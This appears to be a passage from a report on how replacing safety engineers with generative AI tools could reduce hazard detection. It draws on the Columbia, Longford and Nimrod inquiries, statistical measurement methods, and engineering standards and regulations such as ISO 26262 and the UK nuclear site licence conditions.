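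A HAZOP team would have applied the guide word "no" to the flow of hot oil and asked what would happen if it stopped. A 1994 risk assessment of Gas Plant 1 focused on broken equipment and operator error, and none of its scenarios included the process upsets that occurred on the day of the accident.

According to the judge who sentenced Esso for breaking safety law, only one man at the plant understood the danger. He was a navy-trained maintenance fitter, and he left just before the explosion. The coroner also mentions a production coordinator who said he had realised that an impact could crack the steel if it got too cold. So there was some knowledge of the hazard, but it didn't reach the people deciding what to do with the oil.

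The Royal Commission concluded that operators and supervisors didn't know how dangerous the loss of hot oil was because Esso hadn't taught them. It was more cautious about the effect of the engineers' move, which it said "appears to have had a lasting impact" on how people ran the plant. Esso hadn't assessed the risks of the move beforehand, although the Commission believed that the company's own procedure for managing changes required it to.

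The Commission was even more cautious about cost cutting. It found that Esso's "asset management practices or policies may have been a contributing factor" to the accident, but only "insofar as" the missing HAZOP and the reduced supervision, including the transfer of engineers, resulted from the company's desire to control its operating costs. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which quotes this passage, thought the Commission had been too kind to Esso.

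Esso denied that the move had mattered. One of its managers told the Commission that the data system had kept the engineers informed and that the plant manager was himself an engineer, though he was away on the day of the accident. An Exxon study, summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon*, found that staffing and maintenance levels had not contributed to the accident. But Hopkins considers the removal of the engineers crucial.

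The HAZOP is much less disputed. Exxon accepted in its own study that a HAZOP would most likely have identified the hazard. O'Meara argues in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice* that the jury that convicted Esso must have agreed, because one of the charges depended on proving beyond reasonable doubt that a competent team would have found it. The claim that Esso skipped the study because it had moved its engineers is weaker. Esso did HAZOPs at the other two gas plants two years after the move, so having its engineers in Melbourne didn't prevent it from doing them.

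### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech, *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach.

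Cost was plainly a motive for the changes before this accident. A 1998 defence review led the Ministry of Defence to set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20% in about five years. The inquiry's chapter on the period, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, also describes a programme begun in 2002 to reduce staff by 20 to 40%. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, stopped doing full airworthiness audits, and gave industry more of the work that uniformed staff used to do. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of low staffing and declining experience, but the ministry dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

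The aircraft's safety case was the check that suffered. The contractor BAE Systems drew up the first two phases, the ministry's Nimrod team did the third, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The ministry accepted BAE Systems' work with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Nimrod team's leader was busy delivering savings and reorganisation, and told the inquiry he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of airworthiness oversight above him.

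The Nimrod safety case missed the fire risk from the aircraft's hot pipes and from the modification that let it refuel in the air. In a speech at the *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave later described the safety case as a large amount of paper saying that the aircraft was safe. Several groups had handled the document, but an adviser who trusts the author and a customer who trusts both add little to the chance of finding an omission.

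Of the three inquiries, the one into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 drew the firmest link. It called the organisational pressures and failures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. It also found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

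But the cuts can't explain everything about this safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry's view that the work was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry also criticised individuals, and held that the pressure on them partly explained their failures but didn't excuse them.

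The design flaws were also much older than the cuts, and had survived for years while the RAF still had its chief engineer and full audits. The cuts therefore didn't cause people to overlook the hazard originally, but they may well have spoiled the best opportunity to find it. Some critics think the inquiry blamed the wrong period. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a campaign website, claims that the RAF's direct airworthiness budget had already been cut by 28% three times in a row from 1991. If that is right, cuts in general deserve more blame and the savings after 1998 less.

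### What carries over to AI tools

Columbia is the closest parallel because a tool remained in use after most of the people who understood it had left. A company can likewise keep using a hazard-analysis tool after the engineers who tested it leave. Their successors will know how to operate it and may know rules of thumb such as "it lists too many trivial hazards", but they are less likely to know when those rules stop being true. An engineer who has deleted hundreds of trivial entries could dismiss a serious one for much the same reason that the Houston team dismissed Crater's warning.

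Generative tools are worse than Crater in that they have no written range for hazard analysis. Crater had one, so anyone could compare the 1,200-cubic-inch piece of foam with the 3-cubic-inch limit. Testing a language model on emergency brakes doesn't show how well it will analyze infusion pumps, yet it will answer questions about both equally fluently. People were tempted to use Crater outside its range because it was quick. Generative tools are also quick, and they will produce an answer to almost any question.

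Longford comes closest to substitution, because Esso relied partly on a data system to make up for the engineers' absence. The system sent readings to Melbourne, but it couldn't explain them to the operators as an engineer could. A modern AI assistant might do better, since the brittleness of cold steel is textbook knowledge. An operator who asked a language model about ice on a vessel that normally runs at 100°C might well have got a useful warning, but would still have had to think of asking.

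A generative tool might also have produced the HAZOP for Gas Plant 1 that Esso kept putting off. Even a worksheet with many invalid scenarios could have prompted an engineer who knew the plant to think about the loss of hot oil.

The same tool would probably have helped less with Columbia's leading edge. Oswald said that nobody in the shuttle community had imagined that foam could break it, and a model trained on the community's documents would probably have missed the danger too. The tool might not have helped with the Nimrod either. A team that already believes an aircraft is safe can use a generative tool to write a more polished argument that it is, for much less than £400,000.

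All of these comparisons are limited because none of the organisations used generative tools or replaced its engineers with software. Boeing hired other engineers, Esso kept its engineers in another city, and the Ministry of Defence paid contractors. The Houston team also spent days arguing about a single calculation, so its mistake had little to do with the kind of inattention that can set in when someone approves one AI draft after another. People wrote the Nimrod's bad safety case without any help from AI, so a fair comparison has to set AI tools against engineers as they actually work.

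### How much can three accidents prove?

An inquiry works backwards from an accident, so it never examines the organisations that cut engineers and had no accident. This matters because cuts and reorganisations are so common. Suppose that 90% of large engineering organisations cut or moved engineers in a given decade, and that this had no effect on safety. The chance that all three organisations behind three randomly chosen accidents had done so would still be 0.9³, or 73%. If only half of organisations had done so, the chance would be 12.5%. The real proportion is unknown, and these three accidents aren't a random sample, since people retell them partly because of the cuts.

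A better test would compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that didn't. If 60% of the accident group had cut engineers beforehand, that figure would only be informative alongside the figure for the other group. If 50% of the other group had also cut engineers, the odds of an earlier cut would be 1.5 to 1 in the accident group and 1 to 1 in the other, an odds ratio of 1.5. If the figure were 60% in both groups, there would be no association between cuts and accidents.

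Even an odds ratio of 1.5 might have another explanation, such as old equipment. Columbia first flew in 1981, Gas Plant 1 opened in 1969, and the Nimrod was over 30 years old. Old systems have more worn parts and undocumented modifications, and their owners may not want to spend money on them. Old systems could therefore have both more accidents and more staff cuts without the cuts causing the accidents.

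Inquiries sometimes find that staff cuts played no part in an accident. Esso had reduced its maintenance staff at Longford from 67 to 58 over five years, and the Royal Commission concluded that this didn't contribute to the explosion. Some jobs matter more than others for finding a particular hazard. Losing nine people who repaired valves would create a different problem for a company from losing the only two who knew how the steel behaved in the cold.

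Hindsight also makes missed hazards look easier to find than they were. The Royal Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would have failed to reveal factors that contributed to the accident, but it already knew which ones to look for. Its conclusion is probably right, because a HAZOP directly examines loss of flow and Exxon's own study largely supported the same view. It would be harder to say that the danger foam posed to the shuttle's leading edge would have been found, because even the more experienced engineers in California would have got it wrong.

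Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly. Suppose a plant has one every 1,000 years on average, and losing its engineers doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 24 accidents at plants that kept their engineers and 47 at plants that lost them. That means following about 1,000 plants of each kind for 24 years. A company replacing engineers with AI tools this year can't wait that long, so it would have to measure how many errors its people find before those errors cause an accident.

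## Why might an organisation not notice that it finds fewer errors?

A company that replaces a safety engineer with a tool can see the savings in its next budget, but it may never learn which hazards it now misses. If the remaining engineers overlook a hazard, the company's records don't show it until somebody complains or gets hurt. Siddique adds that companies usually keep their incident records private, for fear of lawsuits and to protect intellectual property, so they can't easily learn from each other's missed hazards either.

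Companies count the errors their reviews find, but a fall in that count can mean either better designs or worse reviewing. Suppose a typical project has 100 errors and reviewers find 80 of them. After the company brings in an AI tool, they find only 60. The designs may have improved, so that there are only 75 errors and reviewers still find 80% of them, missing 15. Or there may still be 100 errors, of which reviewers now find 60% and miss 40. The review log is the same in both cases, and a manager who bought the tool to improve designs will probably prefer the first explanation.

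The number of logged review comments can rise even while detection gets worse. If reviewers used to find 80 of 100 errors and now find only 60, but an AI reviewer adds 40 comments about naming and layout, the log grows from 80 entries to 100 while the number of missed errors doubles from 20 to 40.

### Waiting for accidents

Accidents are a less ambiguous measure, but they are too rare. Suppose an organisation expects one serious accident every five years, and its rate doubles. To detect this statistically, it first picks a number of accidents, c, that the old rate would produce no more than 5% of the time. It then needs a period long enough for the doubled rate to produce at least c accidents 80% of the time. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution with an expected number m, the chance of at least c is:

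P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) × m^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to c − 1

| Period | Expected at old rate | Expected at doubled rate | Accidents needed (c) | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 25 years | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 45 years | 9 | 18 | 15 | 4.1% | 79% |
| 50 years | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |

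The organisation therefore needs 45 to 50 years to detect the increase, and by then it will have had about 18 to 20 accidents, half of which wouldn't have happened at the old rate. This estimate holds only if the organisation knows the old rate exactly and nothing else changes for half a century. If it accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, it still needs about 23 years.

Because the organisation already expected an accident every five years, the first one is only weak evidence that detection has got worse. A sensible organisation would investigate it rather than wait for more accidents, but the investigation may find the hazard that people missed without establishing whether they now miss more hazards than they used to.

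Recalls and lawsuits give some companies strong feedback, but not all. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) distinguishes three kinds of accident. Small workplace accidents are so frequent that a company can measure safety by counting them. Air crashes and hotel fires are rarer, but each one leads to improvements. Accidents such as nuclear meltdowns must be kept so rare that designers can't learn from past ones and have to rely on predictions.

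An organisation is less likely to notice that it has missed a design error when few of its products are in use. If an error causes harm once per 100,000 vehicle-years, a carmaker with 400,000 affected cars on the road will see about four cases a year. With the same rate per aircraft-year, the operator of a fleet of 50 aircraft would wait an average of 2,000 years for the first case.

Even a carmaker gets this feedback late. If it cuts its safety team this year, the cars that team was designing may not go on sale for three years, and a clear pattern of complaints may take another year or two to emerge. By then, the saving will have appeared in four or five budgets, and the manager who made the cut may have moved on. The complaints also don't show which check failed, or whether it would have failed without the cut. Ford concluded that its automated systems had fallen short, but its recalls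 cover both old and new faults. A mass-market company will eventually notice if its products get much worse, as the objection says, but the objection is much weaker for rare, severe failures and for small fleets.

### The schedule ratchet

Siddique describes a "time compression ratchet" that can make a small loss in error detection grow. A tool drafts an analysis in minutes, so a manager reasonably shortens the schedule. The engineers then find fewer hazards, but the document looks as good as the last one, so the manager shortens the schedule again.

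His formula for an engineer who reviews a tool's draft can illustrate this. The table uses his assumed values and cuts the hours by 40% each time.

| Schedule | Hours | Hazards found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 70 |
| After one cut | 24 | 68 |
| After two cuts | 14.4 | 67 |
| After three cuts | 8.6 | 66 |

Cutting the review hours saves the company 31 hours and shortens the list by only about four hazards, a change nobody is likely to notice. In this example, the engineer found 85 hazards when working without the tool, so most of the drop came from switching to tool-first review, before the company cut the hours. Engineers with a fifth of the time will probably also correct fewer of the tool's wrong ratings, an effect the formula doesn't include.

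Siddique suggests using his model to set a minimum number of hours, below which the team does worse than an engineer without the tool. His example has no such minimum, because tool-first review does worse than the engineer alone even with all 40 hours.

He also conjectures that engineers at first follow a new tool too closely, then learn to compensate, and may later become complacent. If so, a company that tests its reviewers a year after introducing the tool might test them when they are performing best and wrongly conclude that the shorter schedule is safe.

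Nobody seems to have measured the ratchet in safety engineering, but there is some evidence from ordinary software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company who had reviewed code both before and after AI tools began writing it. Of these, 42% said they now felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% said they felt it less often. 47% said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said leaders assume that AI can do a job in 40 minutes and don't allow for the time it takes to review the code.

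These are self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so developers annoyed about reviewing may be overrepresented. Another group in the same survey was much more positive, with 78% saying AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% saying it had made them worse. Both results could be accurate if AI catches many small mistakes while people read less carefully. But they suggest a company shouldn't rely on its reviewers' general impression of quality to warn it about a decline.

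*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records instead. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer, and the company reached it about ten months later. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

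Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but about four times as many went through without a comment. For every 100 changes before, there were now 310. Reviewers had commented on 39 of the 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310, so the number without a comment rose from 61 to about 245. The company's target counted merged changes, so it couldn't show this increase.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, which He and colleagues reasonably take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated review, which by then covered 84% of changes, may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, and He and colleagues accept that this measure misses defects and incidents.

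### Drift towards accidents

Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a large risk. Work has to stay within three limits: the company must stay solvent, the workload must be bearable, and the work must be safe. Managers push to save money and staff look for easier ways to do things, and both tend to move the organisation towards the safety limit. People discover which shortcuts are possible through everyday variations in how they work.

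When a system has several layers of protection, weakening one usually has no visible effect. Take the earlier example of three independent checks that each catch 80% of errors, or 48% after cuts. In a project with 100 errors, the average number that get past all three is:

| Checks weakened | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| One | 2.1 |
| Two | 5.4 |
| Three | 14.1 |

All three teams made the same cut, but the first cut lets through about one extra error per project and the third nearly nine. According to Rasmussen, the limit of safe behaviour for one person depends on what others have done to their own defences.

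One of his examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different departments and companies had made decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, lorry loads and timetable, each trying to be cost-effective. None of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had used up.

Rasmussen drew on court reports about Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters. Like the inquiries into Columbia, Longford and the Nimrod, his evidence therefore leaves out organisations that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which is evidence that his theory is coherent but not that real companies behave this way.

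Drift also isn't inevitable. Airlines have competed fiercely on price for decades while flying has become far safer, probably because investigators examine every crash and regulators act on what they find. Rasmussen accepted that safety campaigns can counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. He thought it more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation is.

### When checking costs more than producing

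Several papers from 2026 argue that AI is making this kind of drift more likely because it has cut the cost of producing work much more than the cost of checking it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of checking as:

cost = w × t / S

Here S is the checker's experience, w is the wage that someone with this experience can earn, and t is the time before an error becomes apparent. For a compiler error, t is measured in milliseconds, and for a missed hazard it may be ten years. Experience reduces the cost unless wages rise faster than experience. If a checker has twice the experience and three times the wage, the cost is 1.5 times as high.

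A company does better to use work unchecked when checking costs more than it is worth to the company, because it keeps the saving while other people bear part of the harm. This is an economic model without data. It multiplies the wage by the delay to estimate the cost of checking, which is crude because a ten-year delay doesn't lengthen a HAZOP meeting. But the model fits the fact that AI tools spread first in work where people can check the result in seconds.

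*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) presents a second model, which explains why customers may stop paying for careful work. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if g × Δq is at least the cost of checking, where Δq is the difference in quality between careful and quick work, and g is the checker's ability to tell them apart. For hazard analyses, g may be very small, because careful and quick analyses can look identical on paper.

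Suppose a careful analysis is worth $100,000 to a customer and a quick one $40,000, and half the consultants do careful analyses while the other half do quick ones. A customer who can't tell the difference will pay at most the average, $70,000. If a careful analysis costs $80,000 to produce, the careful consultants lose money and leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection. It should be weaker in safety engineering than in most markets, because customers often know a consultant's reputation and can ask how the team did the work.

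A long, detailed document also used to be some evidence of effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers, which once took enough time and expertise that writing one was a sign of seriousness. A manager who judges a hazard analysis by its length can likewise be misled, because an AI tool can produce a long one with little effort.

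But AI can also reduce the work of checking. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher directed AI agents on work ranging from application code to the design of a processor in five weeks. A small, trusted program checked the mathematical proofs, so no person had to review them. This is the researcher's account of his own project, but a proof checker isn't affected by fatigue or by a tool's good record, as human reviewers can be.

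Such methods work where somebody can state exactly what to check. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a program that measures the geometry of an AI-designed wing spar and rejects it if it doesn't conform. People still have to judge whether the spar is otherwise adequate. Similarly, a proof could establish that a brake controller never brakes at full force when the camera and radar disagree, but it couldn't establish that the engineers have thought of every hazard.

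### What a company could measure sooner

Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". He noted that for systems where accidents must be extremely rare, the safety calculation assumes that operators will test each defence separately while the system is running. A company could similarly measure how many errors each of its checks catches.

The easiest way to tell whether designs have improved or reviews have got worse is to count the errors that turn up late and force a design change. In the earlier example, reviewers at first found 80 of 100 errors and later found only 60. Suppose later tests catch 80% of the errors that reviewers miss. The tests originally caught 16 of the 20 missed errors. They now catch 12 if the designs have improved, or 32 if the reviews have got worse.

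A later check can reveal that an earlier one is missing more errors only if the later check stays as good as it was. If cuts also reduce the share of errors that tests find to 48%, the tests find 19 of the 40 remaining errors, close to the original 16. Tests also won't find a hazard that never became a requirement, and after the last check before release, only customers can find the errors it missed.

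Near-miss reports can show a change much sooner than accidents because they are more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 near misses for every accident. The organisation that needed 50 years to detect a doubling from accidents could then detect it from near misses in six months. This assumes that people keep reporting at the same rate, but they may report less when they are overworked or more when a good manager persuades them to, so this count can be ambiguous too.

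A company could also pay two teams to analyse the same system without seeing each other's work. If each team finds 60 hazards and 48 are on both lists, each found 80% of the other's hazards. If a later pair also finds 60 each but has only 39 in common, the figure is 65%. These percentages probably overestimate the share of all hazards that each team finds, because both teams may miss the same ones. If both start from the same tool's draft, their lists will overlap more and detection will seem to have improved, so at least one team should work without it. Duplicating one analysis in ten would add about 10% to the total cost of analysis.

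The most direct way to measure how well engineers detect errors is to plant known faults in the material they review. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Whoever runs the test could alter a hazard analysis, as in the trial suggested earlier, but would have to keep a list of the changes and undo them all before anyone used the document.

Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted faults one year and 65 of 100 the next. Using the combined detection rate of 72.5%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.725 × 0.275 × 2/100) = 0.063, so the fall of 0.15 is 2.4 standard errors. If detection hadn't changed, a fall at least this big would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points, so the company could be fairly confident that detection had got worse, but not of how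 much. With only 20 faults a year, the same percentage fall, from 16 to 13, could easily be chance. A company could reach 100 by planting ten faults in each of ten projects, although it would need somewhat more if some teams are much better than others.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones, because someone has to think of them, and reviewers may learn to recognise the organiser's style. If engineers first lose the ability to find unusual hazards, they could keep finding 80% of the planted faults while missing more and more of the real ones. Errors that the company found late, or that led to recalls elsewhere, would make the test more realistic. The lost radar setting in Paccar's trucks would be a good error to plant, because experienced people have already missed it once.

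## What do engineering rules require, and which safeguards keep expertise in place?

A carmaker that replaced most of its safety engineers with an AI tool would break few rules. Most engineering rules cover the competence of the people who remain, the tools they use or the documents they sign, and a company can often satisfy them with far fewer experts. A few regulators, mainly in nuclear power and aircraft design, can intervene before a company cuts its staff.

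| Kind of rule | Example | Effect on replacing experts with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Staff competence | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | Mostly documents it |
| Tool qualification | ISO 26262 Part 8, DO-330 | Slows it for software, barely affects hazard analysis |
| Organisational change | UK nuclear site licences | Can stop it |
| Personal responsibility | US engineering licences | Slows it where a licensed engineer has to sign |

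### Competent people, but how many?

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both require a company to ensure that people with safety responsibilities are competent for their roles. Under IEC 61508, the company considers factors such as training, relevant experience and how serious the consequences of a mistake could be. It must also assess competence more rigorously when a design or way of working is new, which would apply to an engineer using a generative tool for the first time.

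A company that let an untrained graduate approve a tool's hazard analysis would violate these clauses, but they set no minimum number of experts. If a company dismisses eight of its ten safety engineers and the other two are competent, its competence records are still in order. Those records usually list qualifications and past projects, so they also wouldn't show that an engineer had become worse at finding hazards after years of reviewing drafts.

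ISO 26262 does more to protect independent checks. At ASIL D, the functional safety assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, with separate management, resources and release authority. But the assessor could use the same language model as the design team. The current edition dates from 2018, before generative tools were common, and has no rule aimed at this overlap.

### Qualifying the tool

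Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools. The company first determines whether an error by the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide an existing one. If so, it estimates how likely somebody is to prevent or catch the tool's error.

| Confidence that somebody will prevent or catch the error | Tool confidence level | Does the company have to qualify the tool? |
|---|---|---|
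| High | TCL1 | No |
| Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Low | TCL3 | Yes, generally with stricter methods |

A company can therefore avoid qualifying an AI tool by arguing that its engineers will catch the tool's mistakes. That argument is reasonable for code that goes through a compiler and thousands of tests, but much harder to justify for a hazard list, given how often Skitka's students missed events that their aid didn't flag.

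The aviation tool standard, DO-330, comes closer to a test of whether a tool can replace an engineer's work. A company has to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step in the software standard DO-178C if nobody verifies the tool's output in the usual way. The qualified tool has to give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces. A manager who wanted to drop code reviews because an AI tool reviews the code would have to meet that requirement. But aircraft makers look for hazards in a separate system safety assessment, which DO-178C doesn't cover.

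IEC 61508 has a similar gap. It puts tools that help write requirements in its least demanding class if they can't generate code. All three standards set the strictest rules for tools that affect the code directly, because a faulty compiler can ruin a good design. The rules are looser for an AI tool that drafts the hazard list, although an omission there can be just as dangerous.

Siddique argues that qualifying a tool addresses whether its output is correct but ignores how that output affects the person reading it. This is slightly unfair to ISO 26262 and DO-330, which both take account of later checks on the output, but their weakness is that they treat the reviewer's ability as fixed. If the tool's list narrows the reviewer's search, or a manager cuts the review hours because the draft arrived quickly, there is less reason to expect that someone will catch an error, even though the tool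 hasn't changed.

Siddique wants companies to qualify the whole workflow instead. For each analysis, an assessor would find out whether the engineer or the tool went first, what evidence shows that the tool is good enough for that arrangement, and how many of the listed hazards came from the tool and were only lightly edited. The assessor could easily answer the first and third questions from version histories. The second is harder, because nobody has measured what share of hazards these tools find.

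Alexander similarly advises companies to monitor error rates in any process that uses generative AI, and to decide from those rates whether to continue. Low-risk uses, such as replacing stock photos, need little oversight. For riskier work, he thinks the effort may be more like building custom software than using a vendor's program, which would remove part of the saving that made the tool attractive.

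An international committee is drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of rules for AI in safety work. Existing functional-safety standards don't fully cover AI, according to BSI, the British standards body. The planned Part 1 includes requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The project builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

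Siddique cites a 2026 committee draft of Part 1 with an annex on AI-based software tools. He thinks the annex repeats the old mistake of treating the tool's output as simply right or wrong. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Committee drafts can still change, so a rule about the effect on reviewers may still be added.

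### Where language models clash with safety standards

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examine uses of language models throughout safety-critical engineering. They expect large efficiency gains, but the models still make errors, and their output may not meet the quality requirements for safety-critical work. They classify each use by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is, then compare the safeguards with those for older engineering software.

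Errors are much easier to detect when they have visible effects. A syntax error stops generated code from compiling, but a missing hazard gives no visible sign. Thomas and Wagner also warn that engineers may reject a useful tool without good reason, which could be a serious mistake with tools that find old faults in code.

Repeatability is another source of conflict. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so a company can test one version and rely on the result. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* that language models are sensitive to small changes in how a request is worded. ISO 26262 also ties a tool's evaluation to a particular version, which is awkward if the vendor updates the model every few months.

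Otten and colleagues propose basing oversight of each use of an AI model on its risk, which depends on how autonomous the model is and how much harm a wrong output could do. They define four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model only improves what the engineer has written. At the second, it suggests ideas and the engineer approves each one. At the third, it does a whole task, such as writing a set of requirements, while people monitor it. At the highest, nobody checks the output before the company uses it. They rate automated requirement writing as medium risk, so the company has to validate the tool first and keep a person in the loop.

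The scheme is cheap and easy to apply, but a use can move up a level without anyone changing the tool. Suppose a company cuts four of the five people who monitor the tool's requirements, and the fifth now approves 50 sets a week without reading most of them. The procedure still describes a supervised tool, but in practice the work is fully automated. Otten and colleagues warn that continuous use of such tools can lead engineers to lose domain knowledge, so a company would need to reconsider the level regularly, and certainly after every staff cut.

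### A regulator that can halt staff cuts

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. The last requires the operator to keep enough people and money to run the site safely. Before changing its organisation or resources in a way that may affect safety, the operator has to classify the change by its safety significance and document why it is safe. If ONR tells the operator to halt the change, it can't resume without ONR's consent. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, gives the full text.

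This condition covers unfilled posts as well as dismissals. Each operator keeps a "nuclear baseline", which lists the posts that could affect nuclear safety and the skills they require. If a safety analyst retires and the company buys a tool instead of hiring a successor, an inspector can see the gap in the baseline. Inspectors also check that the people in the listed posts can realistically do the work.

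ONR expects operators to guard against "salami slicing", splitting a large change into small ones that each look harmless. An operator that assessed each of the three cuts in the earlier calculation separately could approve them all. Operators also have to judge a change by the impact it would have without any safeguards, so they can't call the loss of their analysts minor just because they expect the new tool to work well.

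Other nuclear rules have similar requirements. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) quotes an International Atomic Energy Agency requirement to analyse organisational changes in advance if they might be important to safety. It also quotes a standard agreed by Western European regulators that requires an operator to always have enough competent staff in house to understand its plant's safety case.

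Aircraft designers in Europe face a comparable rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency must approve significant changes to an approved design organisation before they take effect, and its guidance gives a substantial reduction in the number or experience of staff as an example. For chemical plants in Britain, the Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 2003 on assessing organisational changes at companies with major hazards, but it is only advice, and there is no licence condition like the nuclear one. ISO 26262 doesn't require a carmaker to show a regulator that a round of job cuts is safe.

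At Longford, a regulator with the power to halt the engineers' move might have made Esso assess the risks first, which suggests why outside enforcement matters. However, nobody seems to have measured whether the nuclear rule prevents errors, and a determined company could produce the justification as a formality, perhaps with a generative tool.

### The intelligent customer

A British nuclear operator that buys in safety work has to be an "intelligent customer", which means it knows when it needs the work, can specify it, supervises it, and can judge whether the result is good enough. According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), if a contractor writes a safety case, the operator's own staff have to check that the method was suitable and the data were right. They also need to understand the limitations of the analysis well enough to question it.

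The Ministry of Defence was not an intelligent customer for the Nimrod safety case. A 1998 audit of the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland found a similar weakness. Regulators concluded that years of handing work to contractors had weakened the site's management and technical base, and they made 143 recommendations.

It is unclear whether the duty covers an AI tool. ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or person that provides a product or service under a commercial contract. That definition could cover the vendor of a hazard-analysis tool, but probably not a free model that the operator runs on its own computers. The case for scrutinising the free model is at least as strong, because it has no vendor whose competence the operator can examine.

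ONR also accepts that an intelligent customer doesn't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself. An operator could therefore let a tool do the analysis and keep only the people who can challenge its results. This may work until those people retire. ONR expects operators to plan for succession, but they can't replace ten years of experience just by naming a successor.

### The engineer who signs

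In the US, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal many engineering documents and is personally responsible for them. In its ruling on Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered what this means for AI tools.

In this case, an environmental engineer's mentor, who had reviewed the engineer's draft reports, retired. Without that help, the engineer used AI software to draft a report and a new AI tool to draft design documents for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only glanced over the designs. The designs had misaligned dimensions, which the client found, and lacked key safety features required by local regulations.

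The board ruled that using AI to draft the designs was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without having "responsible charge" of them. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion, and specifically excludes reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them. Taken literally, this definition rules out having an engineer receive a finished AI draft and approve it.

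Such a rule limits how much work one person can sign. In 1,600 working hours a year, an engineer could do 40 analyses at 40 hours each or approve 400 finished drafts at four hours each, and responsible charge allows only the first. But the board was less strict about the report. It accepted the engineer's thorough check, which it considered much like reviewing an intern's draft. Companies could reasonably disagree about how much involvement is enough.

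NSPE's opinions are not legal advice, but state boards enforce similar duties. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) permits AI tools and holds engineers responsible for everything they seal. Under the opinion, engineers should check that the output is complete and accurate, and shouldn't use AI for projects in which they lack established competence. The competence condition would stop a company from giving brake analysis to an engineer who knows only bridges. The condition that engineers check the output is harder to satisfy when that output is a hazard list.

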